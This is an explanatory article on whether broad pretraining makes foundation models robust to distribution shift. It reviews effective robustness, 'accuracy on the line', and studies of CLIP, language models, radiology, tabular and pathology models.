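# Whether Broad Pretraining Makes Foundation Models Robust to Distribution Shift

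## What is distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It usually lowers accuracy, sometimes by a percentage point or two and sometimes to the level of random guessing. Foundation models, which are trained on broad data at large scale and then used for many tasks, often lose less accuracy than earlier models did, and researchers disagree about why.

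Pathology provides a standard example. Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining stained slides of lymph node tissue under a microscope. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect tumour tissue in small images cut from such slides. The network was right 93.2% of the time on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% of the time on images from a different hospital. Random guessing would score 50%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and Koh and colleagues identify staining as the likely main cause of the drop. Sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) show one hospital's tissue as markedly more purple than another's.

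### Kinds of shift

A distribution assigns a probability to every pair of an input x and its correct answer y. The training distribution produced the training examples, and the test distribution produces the examples on which people evaluate or use the model. Data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. The joint probability of x and y factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

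In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the correct answer to each input stays the same. A photograph of a dog taken at night, for example, should still be labelled "dog". In label shift, the mix of answers p(y) changes, but each answer goes with the same kinds of input as before. In winter, for example, a larger share of coughing patients have influenza, but its symptoms are the same as in summer. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 and asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, which he joined in 2023.

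Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers the most common mistake in the area to be giving a shift one of these names without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. The hospital case, for instance, looks like covariate shift, but if the new hospital's pathologists also used a different rule for drawing the edge of a tumour, some of the correct answers would have changed too.

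Shifts also differ in whether the shifted data contain anything new. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that could come from it. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call a shift in-support if every shifted input could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, which is the distribution of the data used to develop the model for its task. Suppose that 90% of the cats in a photo collection are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that a new collection reverses the proportions. The shift is in-support because both collections contain indoor dogs and outdoor cats, but a model that relies on backgrounds such as sofas and grass will do badly on the new one. An out-of-support shift contains inputs that the reference distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as night photographs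 when every reference photograph shows daylight. Natural shifts tend to contain both kinds of input, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues sort the shifted images individually. They train a classifier to tell reference images from shifted ones, then use it to estimate how likely each shifted image would have been in the reference data.

Differences between hospitals can cause both kinds of problem. An unfamiliar shade of purple is out of support, but a model can also make mistakes on images from familiar hospitals if it uses a hospital's visual characteristics to predict the diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models for tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode the hospital of origin. It traced their errors in classifying cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital. *Do Center Biases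 Propagate?* (2026) gradually strengthened the correlation between hospital and label and found that performance declined across models and datasets, although two models trained on text as well as images still performed well on breast cancer slides. Further training can reduce this dependence on hospital characteristics. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), training that targeted stain and scanner differences raised an index of cross-hospital robustness by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, with scores converging towards about 0.9.

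### Two training distributions

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of a foundation model's training. A language model learns to predict text, while CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled photographs of the objects the model must name. Zero-shot use skips fine-tuning, and the user describes the task in words instead. With CLIP, the user provides a list of captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one that fits the image best.

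A fine-tuned foundation model thus has at least two training distributions, so the term "out of distribution" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one. Suppose a model is pretrained on web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, most of them ordinary photographs. A pencil sketch of a teapot is out of distribution for the fine-tuning data, but the model probably saw similar sketches in pretraining. The reverse could be true of a model fine-tuned on a company's internal forms, which don't appear on the web.

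Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately for each training stage. Each stage k has its own distribution D(k), and an input is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D(k), for example if its probability is below a chosen threshold. They illustrate this with a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining covers the code, but the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions may never have included the format. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction rather than lacked programming knowledge, so training it on more programming text would be the wrong remedy.

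Many developers do not disclose their pretraining data, and without a representative sample nobody can compare test data with it directly. Wang and colleagues call a pretraining distribution partially observable if outsiders have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if they have no sample at all. One way to avoid this problem is to study a model trained on a narrow, known corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) considers a language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, and then inserts typos into a chosen share of the words. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, but the model lacks the broad pretraining whose effect on robustness is in dispute.

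### Why a raw drop in accuracy misleads

The obvious measure of robustness is the difference between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. It can mislead in two ways.

A model may score lower on the shifted test because that test is harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, where the training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded wheat heads are harder to pick out, even for a model trained on local fields. A fair comparison therefore keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. A model trained with some images from the test regions scored 63.3% on those regions, and one trained without them scored 49.6%, so the gap of 13.7 points reflects the shift. The tumour detector's two scores come from different sets of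 images, so the gap between them may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

More accurate models also usually do better on shifted data, which makes robustness hard to separate from general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Its one-point lead under shift might only reflect that it is a better classifier in general. To tell, one needs to know what shifted accuracy to expect of an ordinary model that scores 90% on the standard test.

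### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, that expectation is very precise. Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on the ordinary ImageNet test against their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Every model did worse on ImageNet-V2, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

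*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021), which gave the pattern its name, extended the exercise to more than 3,000 models and several kinds of data. A straight line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to accuracy on a later reproduction of it explained 99.7% of the variance. For satellite photographs taken in later years than the training images, it explained 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. These fits are much tighter than existing theory guarantees. The theory bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, which allows wide scatter when that distance is large.

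The line is straight only on rescaled axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so on ordinary axes the trend has to bend near the top. Researchers commonly rescale both axes with the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is accuracy as a fraction. On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 90%, which fits the intuition that the last errors are the hardest to remove. The probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has nearly the same effect.

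Accuracy under shift does not always follow such a line, and the tumour images are the best-known exception. Among networks that Miller and colleagues trained to about 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The scatter persisted after they averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation. Since some networks reached about 95% at the new hospital, its images are not intrinsically much harder, so difficulty alone does not explain the original gap. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the linear pattern. Where the line fails, accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy under shift, and the measure that researchers base on the line becomes unreliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their study to shifts with a strong linear fit.

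### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the line into a measure. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what baseline models with the same reference accuracy achieve:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f))

Here f is the model under study, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy predicted for a model with reference accuracy x. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the baseline models, usually ones trained only on the reference data. With logit scaling, β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the fitted line's slope and intercept.

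In an invented example, baseline models that score 80% on the reference test score 68% on the shifted test. A new model also scores 80% on the reference test but scores 74% on the shifted test, so its effective robustness is 74 − 68 = 6 points. (Its raw drop is also 6 points, but only by coincidence.) A third model scores 90% on the reference test and 80% on the shifted test. If the baseline line has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, it predicts a shifted score of about 83% for a model with 90% reference accuracy. The third model therefore has an effective robustness of about −3 points, even though it is the most accurate of the three on the shifted test.

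Effective robustness therefore doesn't measure how useful a model is, and a technique can even raise it by making the model worse. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique causes. In networks trained to resist deliberately manipulated images, they found that effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, while relative robustness, calculated for one common architecture, averaged −8.5 points.

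The choice of reference test is a more serious problem for foundation models. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the reference test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score low on a reference test that does not match its training data. That low score reduces the accuracy expected of the model on the shifted test, so the same shifted accuracy looks like greater robustness.

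Their fix is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once, fitting a plane instead of a line: β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b). In a parallel experiment, ImageNet-trained models showed 3.9 points of effective robustness on a reproduction of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, and 0.6 points when ImageNet was added. Some of the robustness that studies credit to broad training may likewise come from the choice of reference. However, this method requires a test set for each training distribution, and outsiders cannot build one for a model whose pretraining data are secret.

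Work on language models uses similar controls. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of each shifted score that is predicted by performance on familiar data, then compares results across shifted tests. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models with different pretraining all lay on one line after they were fine-tuned to answer questions, whereas image models with different pretraining had formed several lines. The paper suggests this is because the text corpora resemble one another more than the image collections do.

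### Natural, synthetic and adversarial shifts

In a natural shift, unmodified data differ from the training data because the world or the method of collection differs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual natural tests for ImageNet models, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) and ObjectNet (household objects against varied backgrounds and from odd angles). A synthetic shift comes from deliberately altering existing data, such as by adding blur, noise or fog. Adversarial examples are an extreme form of this, in which someone computes a small change to an input to make the model get it wrong.

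A model that is robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Adversarial examples are also a security problem, because they involve an opponent who searches for the model's weak points. The question of whether broad pretraining makes models robust concerns natural and synthetic shifts.

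### Two explanations

CLIP is well above the line that ImageNet-trained models form on several natural shifts. There are two rival explanations for why a foundation model might do this. The first is that broad training teaches features that carry over to new conditions. For example, a model trained on cats in thousands of settings would learn to rely on the animal's shape, so it would recognise a cat in a setting it had never seen in training.

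The other account, the coverage explanation, is that foundation models seem robust mainly because their training data already include the test conditions. The web contains many sketches, night photographs and pictures of objects from odd angles, so a test that is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet may be in distribution for one trained on the web. In that case, the web-trained model would still fail in conditions that the web does not contain.

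In both accounts, the advantage comes from diverse training data, so showing that diversity helps cannot decide between them. They differ in what they predict for a model pretrained without any sketches and then tested on them. Most of the advantage should remain if features carry over, but disappear if coverage is the explanation.

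## Do pretrained models lose less accuracy when the data changes?

Pretrained models usually score higher on shifted data than models trained only for the task, but their scores do not always drop less between familiar and shifted data. If pretraining raises accuracy equally on both, a model is more useful at a new hospital, for example, though its accuracy still drops by the same amount when the hospital changes. Early studies of text and photographs found both higher scores and smaller drops. In a large 2026 radiology study, however, nearly all of the gain on shifted data also appeared on familiar data.

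### Text classifiers in 2020

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen language models on seven datasets. They created each shift by splitting a dataset by source or by pairing two similar datasets. For example, they trained models on short film reviews by critics and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers. The older models counted words, or fed word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) into networks such as the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time. The newer models, including BERT and RoBERTa, were Transformer networks that their developers had pretrained on large amounts of general text. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned these newer models on each task.

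The pretrained models often had much smaller drops. When models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% on sentences from a different source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a BERT model fine-tuned on telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so the change of genre barely affected its accuracy. The pretrained models also had higher absolute accuracy on shifted data. Models trained on IMDb film reviews all did about equally well on new IMDb reviews, but the pretrained ones did best on reviews from elsewhere.

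Larger versions of BERT did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, although in image recognition larger models had lost less. More varied pretraining data may have helped, since RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the quantity of data cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas some of the older models used GloVe word vectors, which were trained on about 840 billion.

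Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could detect inputs that didn't belong to the task. They trained classifiers on film reviews, mixed in unrelated text such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware, and treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, the models without pretraining wrongly flagged nearly 100% of the reviews. Some were more confident about the unrelated text than about the reviews. The pretrained models always did better than chance, but even RoBERTa was often highly confident about unrelated text.

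### CLIP and the ImageNet test sets

In image recognition, the large gains in robustness came with CLIP in 2021. Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between the original ImageNet test and ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction, while CLIP models lose about 6. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, the best CLIP model fell from 76.2% to 70.1%. Humans do about equally well on both tests, so harder images don't make the drop unavoidable. Years of work on training algorithms had produced no comparable gain in robustness on ImageNet-V2.

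ImageNet models are usually tested on five natural variants of the dataset, and ImageNet-V2 is the closest of these to the original. It differs mainly in how crowd workers helped select the photographs. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R look much less like ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes. ObjectNet's random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints remove many of the usual associations between an object and its setting.

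Results on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret than those on the other datasets. Its creators selected unaltered photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified, so ResNet-50 fails on it by construction and similar networks are at a disadvantage. Because of this filtering, accuracy on ImageNet-A also departs from the usual linear relation with accuracy on familiar data, which is why Fang and colleagues leave it out of some of their plots.

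OpenAI's post introducing *CLIP* reports that the model narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data by up to 75%. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Because the two models were equally accurate on familiar data, CLIP's smaller drop also meant higher accuracy on the shifted data.

A model can also lose less accuracy than another without scoring higher on the shifted data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts. They also had higher absolute accuracy on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2, where they lost less accuracy but did not score higher. Outside natural shifts, CLIP generally brought no improvement.

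OpenAI found a similar separation when it fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve, so the gap grew by almost 10 points without the model getting worse on average. CLIP also did badly on some simple images even before this classifier was fitted, reading only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for humans. OpenAI attributes this to poor generalisation to images that CLIP's pretraining did not cover.

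### Harder tests for language models

Later studies of text suggest that the 2020 results were partly due to easy tests. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's pretrained language model T5 on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but this may reflect the similarity of the two kinds of review rather than robustness. They also measured how similar sentiment datasets are in meaning, and the two collections of film reviews that Hendrycks and colleagues had paired were among the most similar.

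They therefore built a harder benchmark, BOSS, which has five tasks and twenty datasets. Each task has one dataset for training and three shifted ones, chosen because they differ from the training data and cause large drops in accuracy. The T5 model that did well on IMDb scored 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of difficult sentences that people wrote partly to fool a model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 36.2%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

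These drops show that pretraining does not make a model robust in general. But they don't show that pretraining fails to help, because BOSS did not include models without it. Yuan and colleagues also selected datasets that caused large drops, and texts written to fool models are difficult as well as unfamiliar. The results therefore overstate how much accuracy a model would lose from an ordinary change of source.

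BOSS also complicates the straight-line pattern found in image recognition. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of task data, then compared performance on familiar and shifted data. On most tasks the relationship was a straight line, but performance on shifted data rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved. In question answering, performance on shifted data rose slowly at first and then faster. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it mostly fell before it rose. In one test of detecting abusive comments, models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on comments altered to cause errors.

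Larger language models without task-specific fine-tuning often did better under shift than smaller fine-tuned ones. With a few Amazon reviews in its prompt, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 87.8% on Amazon, slightly below the fine-tuned T5's 90.9%, but its 77.2% on the shifted DynaSent data was far above T5's 47.4%. Results on question answering were mixed. The larger model scored 64.1 against T5's 37.5 on trivia questions with text from web searches, but 50.4 against T5's 63.8 on questions about CNN articles.

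Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a basic flaw in this comparison. T5 is fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, but nobody knows which of these public datasets are out of distribution for a model pretrained on much of the public web. They regard only text from after the end of pretraining as a confirmed shift for such models. Newer and larger models have the same problem, since a small accuracy gap between two public datasets may mean only that the model had seen data similar to both in pretraining.

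#### Fine-tuning and the amount of pretraining

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) studied how the method of adapting a pretrained model affects its robustness. It tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It compared their accuracy on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles, with their accuracy on 15 other datasets, which included medical articles, Reddit posts and school science questions. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend between the two accuracies regardless of their architecture, and size made little difference. Models given only instructions or a few examples in the prompt were well above that trend, meaning they were more accurate on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with similar SQuAD accuracy.

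The prompted models had a smaller gap, but the best of them did only about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, which scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The extra accuracy from fine-tuning again did not carry over. GPT models also became less robust, for a given SQuAD score, as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

All the models in that study were pretrained, so it is weak evidence of how much pretraining itself contributes. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by comparing versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version on different amounts of task data and interpolated between the results to compare effective robustness at the same accuracy on familiar data.

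More pretraining improved average robustness in sentiment analysis and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. It made no significant difference to average robustness in question answering, although it helped on biomedical questions. Larger models were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis, and even there one shift showed the opposite result. After training on single sentences, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones on new sentences but not on paragraph-length IMDb reviews, so they lost more accuracy between the two.

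Liu and colleagues also found that models used without any task data were not necessarily more robust than models lightly fine-tuned with prompts, whereas Awadalla and colleagues found that they were more robust in question answering. The benefit of pretraining thus depended on the task, at least at this scale, where even the largest of these pretraining sets was only about a third the size of BERT's.

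### Radiology scans

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained radiology models with strong models trained from scratch. They pretrained two models on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources, excluding scans that also appeared in their test datasets. To test robustness, they used seven pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned models to outline structures in scans from one dataset, then tested them on the other, which had different sites, scanners, scanning procedures and patients.

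The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines. A perfect match scores 100. The results below include two earlier radiology foundation models, Merlin and CURIA. For the model trained from scratch, the score on familiar data is calculated from its score on shifted data and the share of its original score that it kept.

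| Model | Familiar scans | Shifted scans | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation (convolutional version) | 84.4 | 74.9 | 9.5 | 88.8% |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | about 10.1 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 10.9 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 9.0 | 87.5% |

Harsy and colleagues conclude that pretraining improved both absolute accuracy and robustness, though the accuracy improvement is much clearer. On shifted scans, nnFoundation scored 4.5 points higher than a model trained from scratch, but it was already about 3.9 points ahead on familiar scans. Its accuracy therefore fell only about 0.6 points less when the data changed.

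Even this small reduction may not be effective robustness. Suppose that baseline models lie on a line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, and that the model trained from scratch is on that line. A model that scores 84.4 on familiar scans should then score about 75.7 on shifted scans, slightly more than nnFoundation's 74.9. One baseline is not enough to locate the line, and the Dice score is not a simple accuracy, but nnFoundation's result is about what one would expect from a model that is better at the task in general.

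The other two foundation models show that pretraining doesn't guarantee even that. On shifted scans, Merlin scored about the same as a model trained from scratch, and its score dropped more. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest drop would have picked CURIA, which had the lowest score of the four on shifted scans.

The gain in absolute accuracy does seem to hold outside the laboratory that produced the model. Harsy and colleagues gave nnFoundation to academic and industrial partners, who trained and tested it on their own data. Pretraining improved results over training from scratch, especially where labelled scans were scarce. The experiments do not show which feature of the pretraining was responsible. They did not separate the effects of scale, diversity and data selection, and the pretraining data, which came from 125 sources, may already include scans much like those at a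 supposedly new site.

### Tables of records

A study of tabular foundation models also found that more accurate models did not have smaller drops in accuracy when the data changed. These models predict one column of a table, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, from the other columns. The user supplies rows with known answers as context, and the model predicts the answers for new rows without further training.

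*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three datasets. One task was to predict whether Americans had voted, using context rows from outside the South and test rows from the South. Another was to predict high levels of lead in children's blood, with the context and test rows split by household poverty. The third was about repaying home-equity credit, and the share of people who repaid differed between the context and test rows.

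Loza and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Performance generally fell under shift, by between 0.003 and 0.060. On shifted data, the models they classed as pretrained on real tables had a median score of about 0.78, compared with about 0.77 for those pretrained on synthetic tables. But the mean drop was larger for the real-table models, at 0.019 compared with 0.012. Loza and colleagues conclude that the real-table models score higher on shifted data because they perform better on familiar data, not because they are more robust.

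That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The differences are small and come from three datasets. Two of the nine models have no results on voting, the dataset with the smallest drops. The grouping is also doubtful, because Loza and colleagues place Google's TabFM among the models pretrained on real data yet describe its training data as hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

The study also addresses a narrower question than the radiology study because all nine of its models were pretrained. It compares kinds of pretraining but does not measure how much pretraining helps compared with no pretraining. In both studies, though, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, as conventional models do.

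### Tissue slides from different hospitals

In pathology, better pretrained models seem to have smaller drops in performance, though differences between hospitals still affect all of them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets, an older kind of image network. They left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, the list of numbers that represents an image. They then sorted each dataset into five groups of images with similar representations, trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They measured the drop by comparing this result with the one they got when they divided the images at random.

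The stronger pathology models, including Virchow2 and UNI2, lost about 0.07 in ROC-AUC on average. The ResNets and some of the earlier or smaller pathology models lost more, up to 0.36. The stronger models therefore had smaller drops as well as higher absolute scores. Increasing model size helped only up to roughly 600 million parameters. The groups stand in for real hospitals, but a computer formed them from the images' features, and they may separate types of tissue as much as hospitals.

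Yajnik and colleagues also searched, within set limits, for the image alterations that did the most harm. Blur, rotation and cropping did little damage, with average scores of about 0.8 to 1.0 across all strengths of alteration. Changes to stain and colour lowered the average to between 0.6 and 0.75, and noise, brightness and compression lowered it to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is around chance. These are worst cases, but staining does differ between hospitals.

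#### Hospital signatures

Other studies test whether a model's representations group images by disease or by hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found that the hospital of origin was easier to predict from the representations than the type of cancer. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a later benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

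PathoROB's robustness index is calculated from the images whose representations are closest to a given image's. Among those that share either its biological class or its hospital, but not both, the index is the fraction that share its class, so 1 is ideal. Kömen and colleagues found values from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 models, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Correcting both the stain colours and the representations did not eliminate the performance drops between hospitals.

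The index leaves out any image that has neither kind of neighbour nearby. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node images, this excludes more than half of the images for every model. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* therefore introduces a measure that covers every image:

margin = (d_hospital − d_biology) / (d_hospital + d_biology)

Here d_biology is the average distance to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. A positive margin means that images are closer together when they share a diagnosis than when they share a hospital.

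On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of 20 pathology models and negative for seven. It ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH to −0.44 for Hibou-L. Even the best models had some images with negative margins. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from any of the 20 models' representations with 91% to 100% accuracy.

Models with higher margins also lost less of their accuracy when the researchers made hospital and diagnosis increasingly correlated in the training data. The rank correlation was 0.88 for images from familiar hospitals and 0.64 for images from new ones. It was weaker for new hospitals because they bring difficulties beyond the misleading link between hospital and diagnosis.

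DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs instead of tissue, was less accurate than all 20 pathology models at telling tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon, at 91.9% against 92.6% to 98.8%. But it was more robust than 11 of them, with a higher median margin of 0.05. Pretraining on tissue had made every pathology model better at recognising tumours, but many of them organised images by hospital more strongly than DINOv2-B did.

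By contrast, further training in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* raised every model's robustness index but changed the models' ability to separate biological classes comparatively little.

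## Where does the robustness come from, and which failures does it not repair?

The robustness of models such as CLIP comes mainly from their pretraining data. Pretraining helps them handle inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but it does little about misleading patterns within that data. Ordinary fine-tuning also removes much of the robustness.

### Five candidate causes

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways, so its robustness had several possible causes. Fang and colleagues examined five: the size of the training set, the distribution of the training images, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to give matching items similar representations and mismatched items different ones. They concluded that the distribution of the training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's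 robustness.

Language was an obvious possible explanation for CLIP's robustness, since CLIP learned from captions while earlier models learned from class labels. A fair test needs the same images with both, and no suitable dataset existed, so Fang and colleagues built one called ImageNet-Captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and they used the web addresses in an older release of ImageNet to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. ImageNet-Captions contains 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, each with its class label and original text. For 94% of them, the text includes the name of the class.

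They then trained one set of models to match these images with their captions, as CLIP does, and another to predict the class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both sets followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text-processing half of OpenAI's trained model raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

A second experiment instead removed the language from a dataset that does produce robust CLIP models, YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million captioned images from Flickr. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The only language processing was the word search for class names. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared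 with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

Prompts and the contrastive loss contributed little. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, including random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, which would also happen if random guesses were mixed into the predictions. Networks trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had almost no effective robustness. For training-set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line.

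The evidence against language supervision as the source of robustness is strong because the compared models trained on the same images, although the model trained on the full original text scored only 31.5% on ImageNet. The evidence for the training distribution is less direct, resting on the elimination of alternatives and on the higher effective robustness of YFCC models compared with ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues measured that difference with ImageNet as the reference test, which Shi and colleagues later showed favours YFCC models. "The training distribution" is also a broad explanation, since it could mean general variety or the presence of particular kinds of image, such as sketches. Experiments that remove a whole domain from the pretraining data can distinguish between these two possibilities.

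### Mixing sources

If variety alone made models robust, pooling images from different parts of the web should help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six public collections of captioned images: YFCC (from Flickr), LAION and Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), WIT (Wikipedia) and a set from the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on up to 15 million images from each source and compared their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on four shifted tests.

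No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, models from all six sources fell on the same trend line.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on an equal mixture of YFCC and LAION, keeping the total at 15 million images. The line for these models lay between the YFCC and LAION lines, so mixing did not combine the strengths of both sources. The line stayed there when the training set grew to all 30 million images. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

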